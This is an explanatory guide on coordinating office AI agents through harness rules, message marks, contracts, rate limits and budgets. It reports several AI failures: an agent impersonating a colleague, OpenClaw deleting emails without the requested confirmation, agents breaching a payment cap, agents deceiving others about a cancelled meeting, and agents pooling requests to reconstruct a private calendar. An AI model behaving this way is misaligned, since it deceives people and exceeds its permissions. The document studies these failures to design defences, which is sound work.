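An office can make these mistakes easier to catch by attaching a short label to any claim that another agent might act on. For Chloe's figures, it could be:

- **Claim:** The sales figures may be ready on Wednesday.
- **Source:** Chloe's message to her agent, Tuesday, 9:05.
- **Checked:** No.
- **Approved by:** Nobody.

The harness should fill in the source and the approval from its own records, because "approved by Ana" is only another claim if the model writes it. The harness should record Ana's approval only after she has approved that exact text, and it should identify her by her account's fixed identifier because display names are not reliable enough. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited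 for an answer until the run ended.

When an agent repeats a claim, the label should still name the original source. Ben's ticket and Ana's message would then both point to Chloe's remark at 9:05, so anyone counting confirmations would count only one.

A 30-word label adds about 40 tokens for each agent that reads it, and filling it in automatically takes people no time. But a correct label doesn't make the claim true, since Chloe may be wrong about Wednesday. An agent may also read "Checked: No" and act on the claim anyway. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, identifying doubtful claims without blocking them kept the error out of the final result in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% without any protection. The harness should therefore refuse certain actions, such as promising a date to a client, when the label shows that nobody has checked the claim.

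Xie and colleagues measured the drawbacks of stricter checking. Their system split messages into single claims and compared each with claims it had already confirmed. It sent contradicted claims back for correction and marked those it could neither confirm nor contradict as unverified. The averages below come from tests with planted errors. "Usable" means the team finished the task without the error.

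| Method | Error kept out of the result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Block contradicted claims, mark unverified ones | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Also verify unverified claims from influential agents | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Verify every unverified claim | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

Blocking and marking gave most of the benefit. Verifying everything used 2.7 times as many tokens and added another five percentage points. An office may gain even less from automatic verification. Xie and colleagues had built a knowledge base to check claims against, but no database records the day Chloe will finish, so somebody has to ask her.

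### Asking a person before acts that cannot be undone

However good the labels are, agents still need their owner's approval for acts such as sending something outside the company, deleting files, paying money and changing who has access to data. If Ana gets 20 requests a day and spends a minute on each, she loses 20 minutes. The work may wait much longer, since a request that arrives as she starts a two-hour meeting may go unanswered until it ends. Requiring approval only for acts that are hard to undo keeps the number of requests down, so she is also less likely to approve them by reflex.

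The harness has to enforce this rule, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to ask first. Privacy Guides reports that Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, asked OpenClaw to recommend which of her emails to delete and told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting them anyway. An agent with permission to read and label mail but not to delete it could not have done this.

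Checking actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. In another EAIR workflow, service agents could each pay an unhappy customer up to $20 without approval, but the company allowed at most $40 per customer per quarter. Together, the agents exceeded that cap in 47 of 60 runs. In one run, the payments had already reached $40 when two more agents looked up the total and paid another $25 between them. The approval rule should therefore apply to the running total as well as to each payment.

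Irreversible acts can also be hard to identify in advance. Meta's engineer could presumably have deleted the agent's forum post, but that would not have reversed what a colleague had already done on its advice. An agent should ask its owner before posting instructions that somebody could use to change access, delete data or spend money, even though the post itself is easy to delete.

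## Setting rules for when one agent may address another

Approval rules cover the few acts that can do lasting harm. They don't cover most messages between agents, because each one is harmless by itself, so an office also needs rules about what agents may send each other and what they should answer. Chat and email systems have had such rules for decades, based on a mark that a program can read without understanding the text.

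### Messages that no program may answer

Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an early chat system, has one command for ordinary messages, PRIVMSG, and another called NOTICE. Programs must never reply automatically to a NOTICE, and servers may not even send back an error message. Kalt (2000) explains in *Internet Relay Chat* that this rule prevents loops between programs that respond to whatever they receive. Kalt expected AI-controlled chat programs to be among those using NOTICE. A similar rule for email would have prevented the 3,500 moderation notices that the vacationer found on returning home.

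Matrix, a newer open standard for chat, has a message type called m.notice. Matrix's *Client-Server API* forbids automatic replies to it and recommends that chat programs display it differently from other messages, so that people can recognize it too.

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), an internet standard also known as RFC 3834, defines an email header line called Auto-Submitted. Its value is "auto-replied" if a program is answering a message and "auto-generated" if a program is sending one unprompted, such as a reminder triggered by a heartbeat. Programs should not automatically answer mail that carries either value.

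Under all three systems, a program should mark its own automatic messages and not answer messages that other programs have marked. Suppose Ana writes to Ben by hand, and both are on vacation by the time the message arrives. Ana's vacation program follows both rules, so what happens next depends on Ben's.

| Ben's program | Automatic messages |
|---|---|
| Marks its replies and leaves marked messages unanswered | 1 |
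| Marks its replies but answers marked messages | 1 |
| Doesn't mark its replies but leaves marked messages unanswered | 2 |
| Doesn't mark its replies and answers marked messages | No end |

So one well-behaved program is enough to stop the loop, unless the other program breaks both rules. Moore adds some precautions for that case:

- A vacation program should send the same notice to the same sender only once every several days, with seven as the default. In the worst case above, Ana's program would then reply once and ignore Ben's next message, for a total of three. This rule would have ended Von Rospach's three-month loop after a single reply from the former employee's account.
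- An automatic reply can carry an empty return address, which leaves a program that wants to answer it with nowhere to write. This fails if the program writes to the visible sender instead, which Moore advises against.
- Each automatic reply should go to only one recipient. A loop may then continue, but it is much less likely to multiply.

The seven-day rule needs adjusting for personal agents. A vacation program can easily detect a repeat because it sends identical text each time, but an agent may phrase every thank-you differently, so its harness would have to count every reply, whatever its wording.

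The harness should also check the mark before it calls the model. The check then takes almost no compute, and the result doesn't depend on the model's tendency to reply to polite messages.

These marks only stop replies. If a heartbeat makes Ana's agent send a new reminder every half hour, the rule permits every reminder because none is a reply. A changed due date usually carries no such mark.

### Agents that are supposed to answer

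Moore's standard applies to any program that analyzes one person's mail and chooses a response, so it covers a personal agent that answers email. If agents followed it strictly, Ana's agent could send a question about the report, marked as automatic, and Ben's agent would have to ignore it. The rule suits vacation notices because they don't need a reply.

Engineers noticed this problem early. *The auto-submitted e-mail header fields* (Palme, 1997) proposed a separate header value, "inter-application", for mail between programs. It came with a counter that started at 0 and rose by one with each automatic reply to an automatic message. An earlier version had counted down from a limit set by the sender. Counting up let the recipient stop a loop by refusing to answer above its own limit, without trusting the sender to have chosen a sensible one.

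The counter proved controversial. By July, Palme had moved it into a separate experimental proposal, *Loop control for the Auto-Submitted e-mail header*, which eventually expired. Moore based the 2004 standard on Palme's work but left the counter out.

The question came up again in 2008, when engineers were writing rules for mail filters that send a notification when a message arrives. In *editheader interaction with mailto notifications* (2008), a discussion on their mailing list, Ned Freed said some of his users relied on one notification triggering another. He planned to allow this up to a limit, by counting the Auto-Submitted lines in each message. But Moore's standard allows only one such line per message, so counting them would not have worked. In July, Leiba and Haardt (2008), in *Sieve Notification Mechanism*, still said that automatic mail "MUST NOT" trigger notifications. By October,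 they had changed this to "SHOULD NOT", which in internet standards allows exceptions.

An office can keep most of the benefit of the old marks by using three types of message. A *request* may receive one answer, while an *answer* or a *notice* may receive no reply. When Ben's agent replies that the report is waiting for figures, the harness marks the reply as an answer, and Ana's harness stops her agent from sending thanks.

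An agent could get around this by putting a new request in every reply, so each request should also include a count of the steps since the exchange began, as Palme proposed. In email, the count could go in the Auto-Submitted line, because Moore's standard lets consenting parties add their own parameters there if the names begin with "x-".

### Text that AI wrote and a person sent

The Auto-Submitted line records how a message was sent, not who wrote it. Moore says that mail a person submits by hand should not carry the line, and IANA's *Auto-Submitted Header Field Keywords* (2008), the official list of its values, takes a missing line to mean that a human created the message. So if Ben copies his agent's text into an email and presses send, other programs will treat it as Ben's own.

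Fast Company's *Your AI is emailing my AI—and nobody's in charge* describes an exchange of this kind. An agent emailed a worker about the state of a shared project. He pasted the email into his chatbot and sent back the reply it drafted. AI wrote both messages, but the standard would require a mark only on the agent's. The article also cites a Gallup survey in which more than half of US employees used AI at work, and 51% of those used it for writing and editing. If offices marked every message AI had helped write, too many would carry the mark for agents to use it to decide what to answer.

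Who decided to send a message matters more for preventing loops. Palme's May draft reserved "inter-application" for exchanges in which no human decides whether each message goes out. An office can therefore define its mark as "no person approved this exact message", though messages that people approve without reading would still go unmarked.

The opposite mistake, leaving an agent's message unmarked, is more dangerous. If an agent opens Ana's webmail in a browser and types as she would, the mail system may be unable to detect that a program sent the message. The message then goes out unmarked, and every other agent may answer it. Offices should make agents send through a connection where the harness adds the mark, and should block them from the ordinary webmail page.

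### How people take requests from an agent

A rule that prevents loops can still allow messages that annoy people. On 1 August, Willison (2026) quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, on what happened when the company's staff connected ChatGPT to Slack. Brockman wrote that people "really don't like" it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would gladly do if the coworker asked. He took this as a sign of how much people care about their relationships and about helping each other.

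Brockman gave no numbers, but he had little reason to invent a drawback of his own company's product. There may also be a simpler explanation. Asking a favor takes effort and uses up a little goodwill, so a request from Ana suggests the matter is important to her. Her agent's request does neither, and Chloe can't tell whether Ana even knows about it.

Google researchers found similar reactions to Team Agent, an agent that served whole teams in one large technology company. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), they interviewed 17 people from 11 of the more than 20 teams that used it. Team Agent could schedule meetings, file bug reports and message people without being asked. One participant said some people "don't really like getting told what to do by an agent", and another compared it to being babysat.

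Several of the complaints concern situations that rules could have prevented:

- Team Agent tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. It had confused belonging to the organization with having a part in the work.
- It left comments overnight on documents, wrongly treating differences between versions as errors. Developers spent part of the next morning going through them.
- It reacted to requests for help in the chat, and colleagues then assumed that somebody was dealing with them. One participant called this a "bystander effect".
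- It proposed meetings that nobody had wanted, so people had to turn down a colleague who hadn't invited them.

Some rules existed but didn't work as intended. A team administrator could list the people whom the agent was allowed to message privately, so a person could be on the list without knowing. One participant didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages. Another told the agent to respond less, and it agreed, but the participant didn't know where it had stored the instruction. An office should keep such rules in settings that everyone can read. It could also copy Team Agent's #NoAgent tag, which people could add to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it.

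Some reactions were positive. One participant called the agent a "lifesaver". Another liked that it had sent a private message when work was drifting from the team's plan, and a third wanted it to nudge colleagues about unfinished tasks. The agent also found a design document that had been lost in the chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the document.

Many participants objected to giving an agent all its freedoms from the start. They compared the agent to a new employee, who gets easy tasks first and more independence after doing them well. One team kept its agent to low-stakes work in its own chat, where colleagues could correct mistakes. Another participant suggested a code of conduct for agents, with additions for each team.

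Qadri and colleagues chose interviewees with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often. The company's employees were unusually used to AI. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper but took no part in the interviews or analysis, and saw only the findings and anonymized quotes. Team Agent belonged to the team, whereas a personal agent speaks for one colleague, so its requests might feel more like that colleague avoiding a conversation. Brockman's remark is closer to the case of a personal agent.

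Together, these accounts suggest that an agent may ask another agent for a fact, such as when the figures will be ready, but that Ana should ask Chloe herself if she wants her to do them sooner. If the agent wrote as if it were Ana, Chloe might respond more warmly until she found out, but the message would lack the mark that prevents loops.

### Five layers of a social harness

Chugh and colleagues want software to enforce rules like these. They call this software a *social harness* because it manages an agent's dealings with other people's agents. It has five layers, each building on the ones below it.

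**Identity.** The harness signs every outgoing message, so the recipient can verify which agent sent it and on whose behalf. This prevents impersonation, but an agent with a valid identity can still make false claims. In one of Chugh and colleagues' tests, an agent falsely told another that a commitment in its owner's calendar had been canceled. The deception worked in every run with GPT-5.4 agents and in 20% to 30% of runs with mixed models. Some agents changed the calendar even after recognizing that nobody had verified the cancellation.

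The communication layer gives groups better tools than separate messages. An agent can use a "gather" to collect an answer from everybody and a "multicast" to send everybody the result. The harness could also let an agent's model start writing only after the group has settled that the agent speaks next. Ordering finished messages isn't enough, because an agent may already have changed a calendar while writing a message that is out of date by the time it arrives.

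Each agent has a personal firewall that checks messages before the agent reads or sends them. Some checks are mechanical, such as whether a message has the right form. Others need a model isolated from the agent to judge whether the sender has the authority to make the claim in the message. For example, an instructor's agent may announce a new deadline to students, but a student's agent may not announce one to the instructor.

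**Shared norms** specify which agents may speak next and about what. For important tasks, Chugh and colleagues propose *contracts*, which are precise, step-by-step rules for one kind of exchange. A contract could require that agents answer a proposal with an acceptance or a counter-proposal and stop sending messages once a meeting is booked. It could also specify how many people are enough for the meeting to go ahead and who may postpone it. The scheduling agents in their experiments had no such rules, and the failures included endless pleasantries and meetings that one reluctant assistant could block.

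For Ben to get half an hour with Chloe, a contract might go like this:

1. Ben's agent asks Chloe's for up to three free half-hours before the deadline.
2. Chloe's agent lists them or answers that there are none.
3. Ben's agent proposes a slot from the list.
4. Chloe's agent accepts or declines. If it accepts, it books the slot and the exchange ends. If it declines, Ben's agent crosses out the slot and goes back to step 3.
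5. If no slots are left, both agents tell their owners and the exchange ends.

People can check this contract before any agent uses it, and Chugh and colleagues name three properties to look for. *Liveness* means that something good eventually happens, even if an agent tries to stall. Each refusal shortens the list, so the agents exchange at most 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 messages before they have a booking or their owners know there is a problem. The contract also needs a time limit in case Chloe's agent doesn't answer. *Safety* means that nothing unwanted happens, and no step here moves the audit or the due date. *Efficiency* is about how many rounds of messages the agents need. If the first slot suits both, four messages are enough.

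The firewall can also use the contract to identify messages to reject. A thank-you after step 4 fits none of the steps, so the firewall can drop it before a model reads it. But a contract can't make agents accommodate other workers. Chloe's agent could list only the three slots that suit Chloe best, and checking its messages against the contract wouldn't reveal this.

**Institutions.** Some misconduct is visible only afterwards, or only to someone who can see several conversations. In another test, several students' agents each made an innocent-looking request about a different day of a professor's week, then combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's calendar. Chugh and colleagues therefore want every agent to keep a signed record that nobody can alter unnoticed, and an authority that can inspect the records and withdraw an agent's access. An employer is already well placed to act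 as that authority.

Chugh and colleagues propose this design but report no test of it, and they leave open how much it would slow agents down. If ten agents each need 20 seconds to write a message, a round takes 200 seconds when they take turns and 20 when they all write at once. Every firewall check that uses a model adds more delay. It is also unclear who would write the contracts, or what agents should do when a contract doesn't cover their situation. An office could begin with contracts for the two or three kinds of exchange that happen every day, where they would be worth the effort of writing.

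### Putting handoffs in a shared record

Perhaps agents shouldn't hand work to each other in conversation at all. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, argue that summaries between agents lose context, that agents running the same model can reinforce a shared mistake, and that people have trouble inspecting private conversations afterwards. At MewDesign, which sells an AI design product, they had agents coordinate through the records programmers already kept on GitHub, a service for storing and discussing code.

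The company runs five "loops", by which Pang and colleagues mean jobs that agents repeat, and not loops that have gone wrong. One plans, one writes code, one reviews it, one releases it for testing, and one reconciles the records after a human-controlled release. The planner doesn't tell the builder what to do. It writes a plan in the record, and the builder reads the approved plan for itself. A specification for each loop has six parts:

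- The *trigger* is the state of the record that makes the loop eligible to run.
- The *context* is what it must read afresh each time.
- The *authority* is what it may and may not change.
- The *verifier* is the evidence that the action worked, preferably from a different source than the agent that took it.
- The *stop* conditions say when it must do nothing or hand the matter to a person.
- The *write-back* is what it must record at the end, including why it stopped.

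Before starting work, a loop also takes a *lease*, a temporary note in the record that reserves the job. This makes it less likely that two agents will change the same thing at once, but it can still happen if both check for a lease at the same moment, find none and start.

Human approval applies to one exact version. If someone approves code for testing and the code then changes, even slightly, the approval no longer counts. In the office of three, Ana's approval of a message promising Thursday would lapse if her agent changed the date to Wednesday.

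Pang and colleagues audited 50 records covering 26 pieces of work. Five code changes reached the stage where a loop could release an approved version for testing. Three went ahead and two stopped before the code was merged. In one case, new code arrived after approval, and the system blocked reuse of the old test results. These cases show that the method can run in a real company and that at least some of its safeguards work. They can't show that shared records work better than conversation, because there are only five of them, there is no comparison group, and Pang and colleagues were reporting on their own company.

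Programming also suits the method unusually well, because code has exact versions and much of the evidence comes from automatic tests. Office work often depends on facts that people don't want in a shared record, such as why Chloe can't meet on Wednesday. A shared record can also cause loops of its own, since any change to it may trigger another agent.

The two approaches fit different parts of the work. The due date, who is responsible for the next step and the reason for a delay can go on the ticket, where agents can read them without asking anyone. When agents need to negotiate over private calendars, they can do so in a short exchange under a contract, then record only the result. If Ben's agent had written "waiting for sales figures" on the ticket on Monday, Ana's agent might not have needed to message it on Tuesday.

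### Written rules for the office of three

Ana, Ben and Chloe could adopt the following rules, which would override their instructions to their own agents. If Ben tells his agent to ask colleagues for whatever is missing, for example, that doesn't permit the agent to assign them work.

| Question | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| What must a message carry? | Its type (request, answer or notice), the owner's name, and whether a person approved the exact text | Harness |
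| Who may ask whom? | An agent may ask the agent of whoever has the next step for a fact, such as a date. Owners ask for work themselves. | Harness for the recipient, model for the difference between a fact and work |
| What ends an exchange? | The answer. An agent that needs more may ask one further question, then must tell its owner. | Harness |
| Who speaks next in the channel? | An agent posts only if a post names its owner. The agent that asked collects the answers and posts the result once. | Harness |
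| Who has to attend? | The handover needs Ben and Chloe. A review of the report needs Ana and Ben and goes ahead without Chloe. Only Ana may postpone it. | Scheduling contract |
| Who may change what? | Ana's agent changes the due date, with her approval. Ben's agent changes the report's status. Chloe's agent changes her calendar. Other agents send a request. | Permissions |
| When must people decide? | When owners' instructions conflict, when a request gets no answer within an hour, and before anything goes to the client | Harness for the hour and the client, model for conflicts |

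The office should enforce these rules as much as it can through permissions and the harness. The model still has to detect when two owners want incompatible things and tell a question from a request for work, so Ana, Ben and Chloe should read a sample of messages to check for mistakes in both.

Giving each object one writer breaks the loop of bookings and date changes on the trigger map, because Ben's agent can no longer book time in Chloe's calendar and Chloe's agent can no longer move the due date. It also prevents revert wars over those objects. Agents can still form loops through them, since Ana's agent may react to the status and Ben's to the date. The two booksellers' programs formed a loop that raised prices into the millions, even though each program controlled only its own price.

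Under these rules, Tuesday would go differently. Ana's agent asks Ben's when the report will be ready. Ben's agent answers that it is waiting for figures, and asks Chloe's agent when they will come. Chloe's agent answers Thursday. Ben's agent adds that date to the ticket, which triggers Ana's agent. Ana's agent finds that the client expects the report on Wednesday and tells Ana.

That makes six messages and changes instead of nine. The figures are still missing, but Ana knows about the conflict as soon as she leaves her meeting. She can ask Chloe herself whether an hour could be taken from the audit, or call the client and ask for another day.

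The office should then repeat its four joint tests, because the rules can cause new failures. For example, nobody can change the due date while Ana is on vacation. Every rule that depends on one person should name a deputy.

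## Limiting how much agents send and read

An office's rules can allow each reminder and still let agents send far too many. Suppose ten people are waiting for the same manager to approve something, and each person's agent may ask the manager's agent, then ask again if no answer comes. Each owner gains from being answered first, and sending another reminder takes almost no effort, so the manager's agent can easily end up with dozens even though all ten agents are working properly.

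### The contest to be answered first

*Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) applies an economic model of this kind of competition to companies that lobby a government for a monopoly. Each company spends money to improve its chance of winning, and the losers don't get their money back.

For reminders, let n be the number of owners, V the value to each of them of being answered first, and c the cost of sending one reminder. In the simplest version, an owner's chance of being first equals their share of all the reminders. An owner whose agent sends x of the X reminders can then expect to gain

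V × x/X − c × x

One more reminder raises the first term by about V × (X − x)/X², so it is worth sending as long as that is more than c. If all the owners keep adding reminders until the two are equal, and all send the same number, the total is

X = V(n − 1)/(nc)

Ten owners with a V of 10 and a cost of 0.1 would send 90 reminders in total, or nine each. If the cost rises to 1, the total falls to 9. The number of owners affects the total much less than the cost does. At a cost of 0.1, two owners would send 50 reminders in total and fifty would send 98.

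Most of the 90 reminders achieve nothing, because each owner would have the same 10% chance if everyone sent only one. But owners would find it hard to stick to one. If the other nine send one reminder each, the tenth does best by sending 21, which raises their chance from 10% to 70%.

The model shows that owners have an incentive to have their agents send more reminders. An owner whose requests go unanswered may well tell the agent to ask more often, which gives the other owners a reason to do the same. The model can't forecast how many reminders an office will get, because real agents don't solve equations and nobody can measure V.

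One of two possible remedies under the model is to change how the manager's agent chooses whom to answer. If it ignored the number of reminders and went by deadline, a second reminder would gain nothing, and the ten owners would send one each, or ten in total. Always answering whoever had sent the most reminders would instead raise the expected total to 100.

The other remedy is to cap reminders or put a price on them. Hillman and Long show that when the biggest spender always wins, a sufficiently low cap on spending leads everyone to spend exactly the cap. With ten agents, a cap of three reminders each would therefore produce 30 reminders, but the recipient couldn't tell from them who is in a hurry. Suppose a quick answer is worth 10 to one owner and 2 to another, and each request's chance of being answered first is again proportional to its reminders. The more urgent request then comes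 first five times out of six if reminders have a price, but half the time if both owners are at a low cap.

The price of sending a reminder should be deducted from an internal allowance, not imposed as extra work. The owners spend 9 in total whether they send 90 reminders at 0.1 each or 9 at 1 each, so making each reminder ten times as much work would save the manager's time by wasting the senders' time.

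### The token bucket

The standard way to limit how fast an agent sends messages is a token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits to send, not the units of text in which models read and write. The harness adds permits at a steady rate r until the agent has a maximum of b, and takes one away for each message. An agent with no permits has to wait. Since it starts with at most b and gains rt more in time t, it can send at most

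b + rt

messages in that time. Network engineers have used the method for decades. Shenker (1997), in *Guaranteed Quality of Service*, an internet standard, describes traffic by its token bucket so that routers can calculate how to handle it.

An agent with a burst of 5 and a rate of 20 messages an hour gets a new permit every three minutes. At nine o'clock it can send five messages at once, but the sixth has to wait until 9:03. It can send at most 25 messages in any hour and 165 in an eight-hour day. A plain cap of 25 per clock hour would be weaker, because the agent could send 25 messages at 9:59 and another 25 at 10:00.

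If 165 messages a day is too many, the office can add a second bucket that holds more permits but refills more slowly, and require each message to take a permit from both. If the second bucket holds 40 permits and refills at 5 an hour, the agent could still send 25 messages in the first hour but only 80 over the day.

The office also has to decide what happens to a message when the bucket is empty. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, gives the options of delaying the message, dropping it, or sending it marked as less important. A delay suits most reminders, but Ben may have finished the report by the time a reminder goes out, so the agent should check again before sending. If the harness drops a message, it has to notify the agent, which may otherwise record that it asked and wait for an answer that won't come. Marking a message helps only if the recipients'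 harnesses act on the mark.

### Why the recipient needs a limit too

If each of a company's 200 agents has that same limit, one manager's agent can receive 199 × 20 = 3,980 messages an hour from the others without any of them breaking it. The first hour could bring 4,975 if every sender also uses up its burst. The textbook chapter notes that such bursts add up fully only if they all come at the same moment, but agents that share a nine o'clock heartbeat could send theirs together.

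Tightening the senders' limit enough to protect the manager's agent would make the agents almost useless. Keeping the manager's agent below 100 messages an hour would mean limiting every other agent to about one message every two hours across all recipients.

Email services already limit what a mailbox can receive. According to Microsoft's *Exchange Online limits*, a mailbox in its business email service can receive 3,600 messages an hour, with no more than a third of those from one sender. The service counts messages from inside the company towards the 3,600 but doesn't block them, so all 3,980 reminders from colleagues' agents would arrive. Microsoft set these limits to combat spam and mass-mailing viruses. An agent that has to read every message would struggle, or at least become expensive to run, long before it received 3,600 an hour, which is one a second.

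Blocking messages can also create new ones. Microsoft's *Upcoming changes to mailbox receiving limits* (2021) explains that when a mailbox reaches its limit, the service notifies the mailbox's user and sends a non-delivery report to anyone whose message it rejects. Each report could trigger the sender's agent, which might then try again. Harnesses should therefore prevent agents from answering these reports and leave any retry to a timer.

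A better way to limit reading is to have owners take turns. The recipient's harness takes one message from each waiting owner, then a second from each, until the agent reaches its reading limit. An owner who sends nine reminders gets one turn in the first round, the same as an owner who sends one, which removes most of the reason to send nine. Network engineers call this *fair queuing*. When some owners have no messages waiting, their turns go to the others, whereas unused permits in a token bucket don't go to anyone else.

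### What the limit should cover

A limit can apply to one agent, a pair of agents, a thread, an owner or the whole company, and each of these limits stops something different.

| Limit on | What it stops | Useful work it may block | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | One faulty agent flooding everybody | Inviting 40 people to a meeting | Many agents writing to one person |
| A pair of agents | A fast reply loop between two agents | A long negotiation, such as planning a conference | A cascade across many pairs |
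| A thread | A pile-on in one channel discussion | A project discussion that lasts for weeks | Agents that carry on in a new thread |
| An owner | An owner gaining extra allowance by running several agents | An office manager's many small jobs | A loop through several owners' agents |
| The company | A runaway total bill | Everybody's work, once one loop has used up the allowance | A flood that hits only one person |

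A limit on each pair of agents can still allow many messages in total. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a limit of 10 messages an hour per pair allows 450 messages an hour. Limits on a thread work best when the harness identifies the thread by the job or ticket it concerns, because otherwise an agent could start a new thread, with a new limit, by changing the subject line. Thread limits also complement hop and breadth limits, which restrict how far and how widely one request can spread.

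Offices should count the agents each message activates, not the number of messages sent. For its sending limits, Microsoft counts a group in the company's address book as one recipient, even if thousands of people belong to it. To prevent message storms, it separately requires groups of 5,000 or more to restrict who can write to them or have a moderator approve each message. That rule would not cover a channel of 50 agents, where a single post can activate 49 of them. Offices should also count the agents activated by changes to calendars and tickets.

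Limits on individual mailboxes can get in the way of ordinary business. Microsoft planned a new limit on the number of outside recipients per mailbox, but *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) withdrew the plan because customers said it caused "significant operational challenges". Microsoft kept the older daily limit on each mailbox and the limit on a whole organization's outbound email, which it had announced in *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025). The customers' complaints were about bulk email to outsiders, not agents, but an office could have a similar problem if one person's agent sends messages for a whole department. Giving that agent a higher limit is better than raising everyone's.

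### Spending budgets

A rate limit counts a ten-word reminder and a copy of the entire conversation as one message each. A spending budget counts the text the model reads and writes, so it also limits exchanges whose messages keep growing. Suppose every message adds 100 tokens and quotes everything before it. A budget of 100,000 tokens for reading runs out after 44 messages. If each message stayed at 100 tokens, the budget would cover 1,000 messages.

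Limits on actions work similarly, and some evidence suggests that they stop loops. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports tests on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. One message kept circulating until the agents reached their action limits. By then, it had caused more than 100 model calls, which the agents' owners had to pay for. An agent that uses all its actions on one pointless exchange may also have none left for its owner's work. The platform also required agents to wait 30 minutes between posts, but this evidently didn't stop the message from circulating.

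An office can reduce the damage by giving each job its own budget, so that a loop about one ticket doesn't use up what the agent needs for its other jobs. It can also reserve part of the day's budget for the owner's requests. Otherwise, a busy morning could leave Ana's agent unable to help her with an urgent client in the afternoon.

An agent should reserve the last part of its budget for giving a useful answer. *POIROT* (2026), a system in which agents work out which of them caused a failure, gives each agent at most eight model calls to prevent endless consultation. An agent that hasn't voted by then is told to give its final answer immediately. A personal agent could use its last call to tell its owner what it had found out and what was still missing. Because the limit applies to each agent, the total number of calls grows with the group. In the larger of the two *POIROT* teams, twelve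 agents could make 96 calls before any of them had to finish.

Budgets can also apply to questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), some agents are told that they may ask the user only a certain number of optional questions and that the system will refuse any more. Steps the rules require, such as getting confirmation before a consequential action, don't count toward the limit. Without that exemption, an agent that had run out of questions would have to abandon the job or act without approval. In an office, the harness should decide which questions are exempt, because a model with few questions left might classify an optional one as required.

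In most offices, the tokens used to write a message count against the sender's budget, and the tokens used to read it count against the recipients' budgets. If Ben's agent uses 200 tokens to write a post and ten agents each read 2,000 tokens to make sense of it, Ben's budget covers about 1% of the total. Counting all of these tokens against the sender's budget would raise c in the contest model and give owners a reason to send less. It could also discourage useful announcements, so posts that the office needs, such as notice of a changed deadline, should not count against the sender's budget.

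### Merging duplicates and withdrawing old questions

When ten heartbeats find the same overdue ticket at nine o'clock, the manager's agent needs only one reminder. Its harness can hold new reminders for a few minutes, group those with the same ticket and request, and show the model one entry with the names of everyone who asked. At an R of 0.72, merging ten reminders into one cuts the expected total from about 36 messages to between three and four.

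Merging similar messages stops bursts of simultaneous reminders and makes repeated ones pointless, but it can hide a difference that matters. If agents send nine messages asking when a report will be ready and a tenth that also says the client now needs it today, the merged entry has to include the new deadline. The harness should merge messages only when structured details such as the ticket, type of request and deadline match, and it should keep the original texts for the agent to check. It should deliver urgent messages without waiting for others to merge them with.

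A question can also become unnecessary while it waits for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modeled several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks a fact and can search the records for it, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. An agent can keep searching after asking, and it withdraws the question if it finds the fact first.

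Searching becomes less promising with each failure, because the fact may not be in the records at all. If p is the chance that it is there, and α the chance that one search finds it if so, then after k failed searches the chance that the next one succeeds is

pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p and α are both one half, the chance is 25% for the first search, 17% for the second, 10% for the third and under 6% for the fourth. A sensible limit on questions would therefore make an agent check the ticket before asking Ben, without making it search all afternoon.

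The researchers also proved that no fixed ranking based on each task alone always gives the lowest total penalty, because answering one question makes all the others wait. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 invented cases with three or four tasks, it cut the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask.

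This result doesn't apply directly to an office. In the model, one controller makes all the decisions and has access to each search's probability of success, and every answer is correct. Agents with separate owners have no such controller. Withdrawing questions is much easier to adopt. When somebody updates the ticket, the harness can remove any unread reminders that the update has answered.

### Waiting longer before each retry

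An agent that gets no answer, or finds a server too busy to accept its message, has to decide when to try again. If Ana's agent sent a reminder at every half-hourly heartbeat, it would send 48 in a day. If it doubled the wait each time, starting at half an hour, it would send six. Engineers call doubling the wait *exponential backoff*.

The waits before retrying should also be partly random. Suppose a server fails while 200 agents are trying to use it, and all of them retry exactly 30 minutes later. The server gets 200 requests at once and may fail again. If each agent instead retries at a random moment within those 30 minutes, the server gets about seven requests a minute.

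In the Anthropic experiment where agents requested a turn 30 times a second, growing delays would have prevented most of those requests. An agent that started at that pace and doubled its wait after every refusal would make only 21 requests in ten hours. But its next wait would be almost ten hours, even if a turn became free a minute later. The harness should therefore cap the wait, perhaps at an hour for office work, and end it early after a real change, such as an update to the ticket.

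### An inbox that chooses what to read

An office depends less on senders' restraint when the receiving agents have the right rules for choosing what to read. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026), a study from the MIT Media Lab, compared two ways for agents to receive messages. Under *push*, each message goes into the model's context (the text the model works from) in order of arrival, and the oldest messages drop out when the context is full. Under *pull*, messages wait in an inbox outside the context until the recipient's own rules select them.

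All of the experiments were simulations. In one, an agent organized up to 20 meetings at once, each with five invitees. After two rounds of replies, it had to propose new times for one of the meetings. With 20 meetings under way, the result depended on what the agent still had in its memory:

| What the agent kept | Proposals that repeated a rejected time |
|---|---|
| The newest messages, until the memory was full | 97% |
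| Whole conversations, dropping the least active | 80% |
| The conversations that the model chose | 58% |
| Every reply | About 11% |

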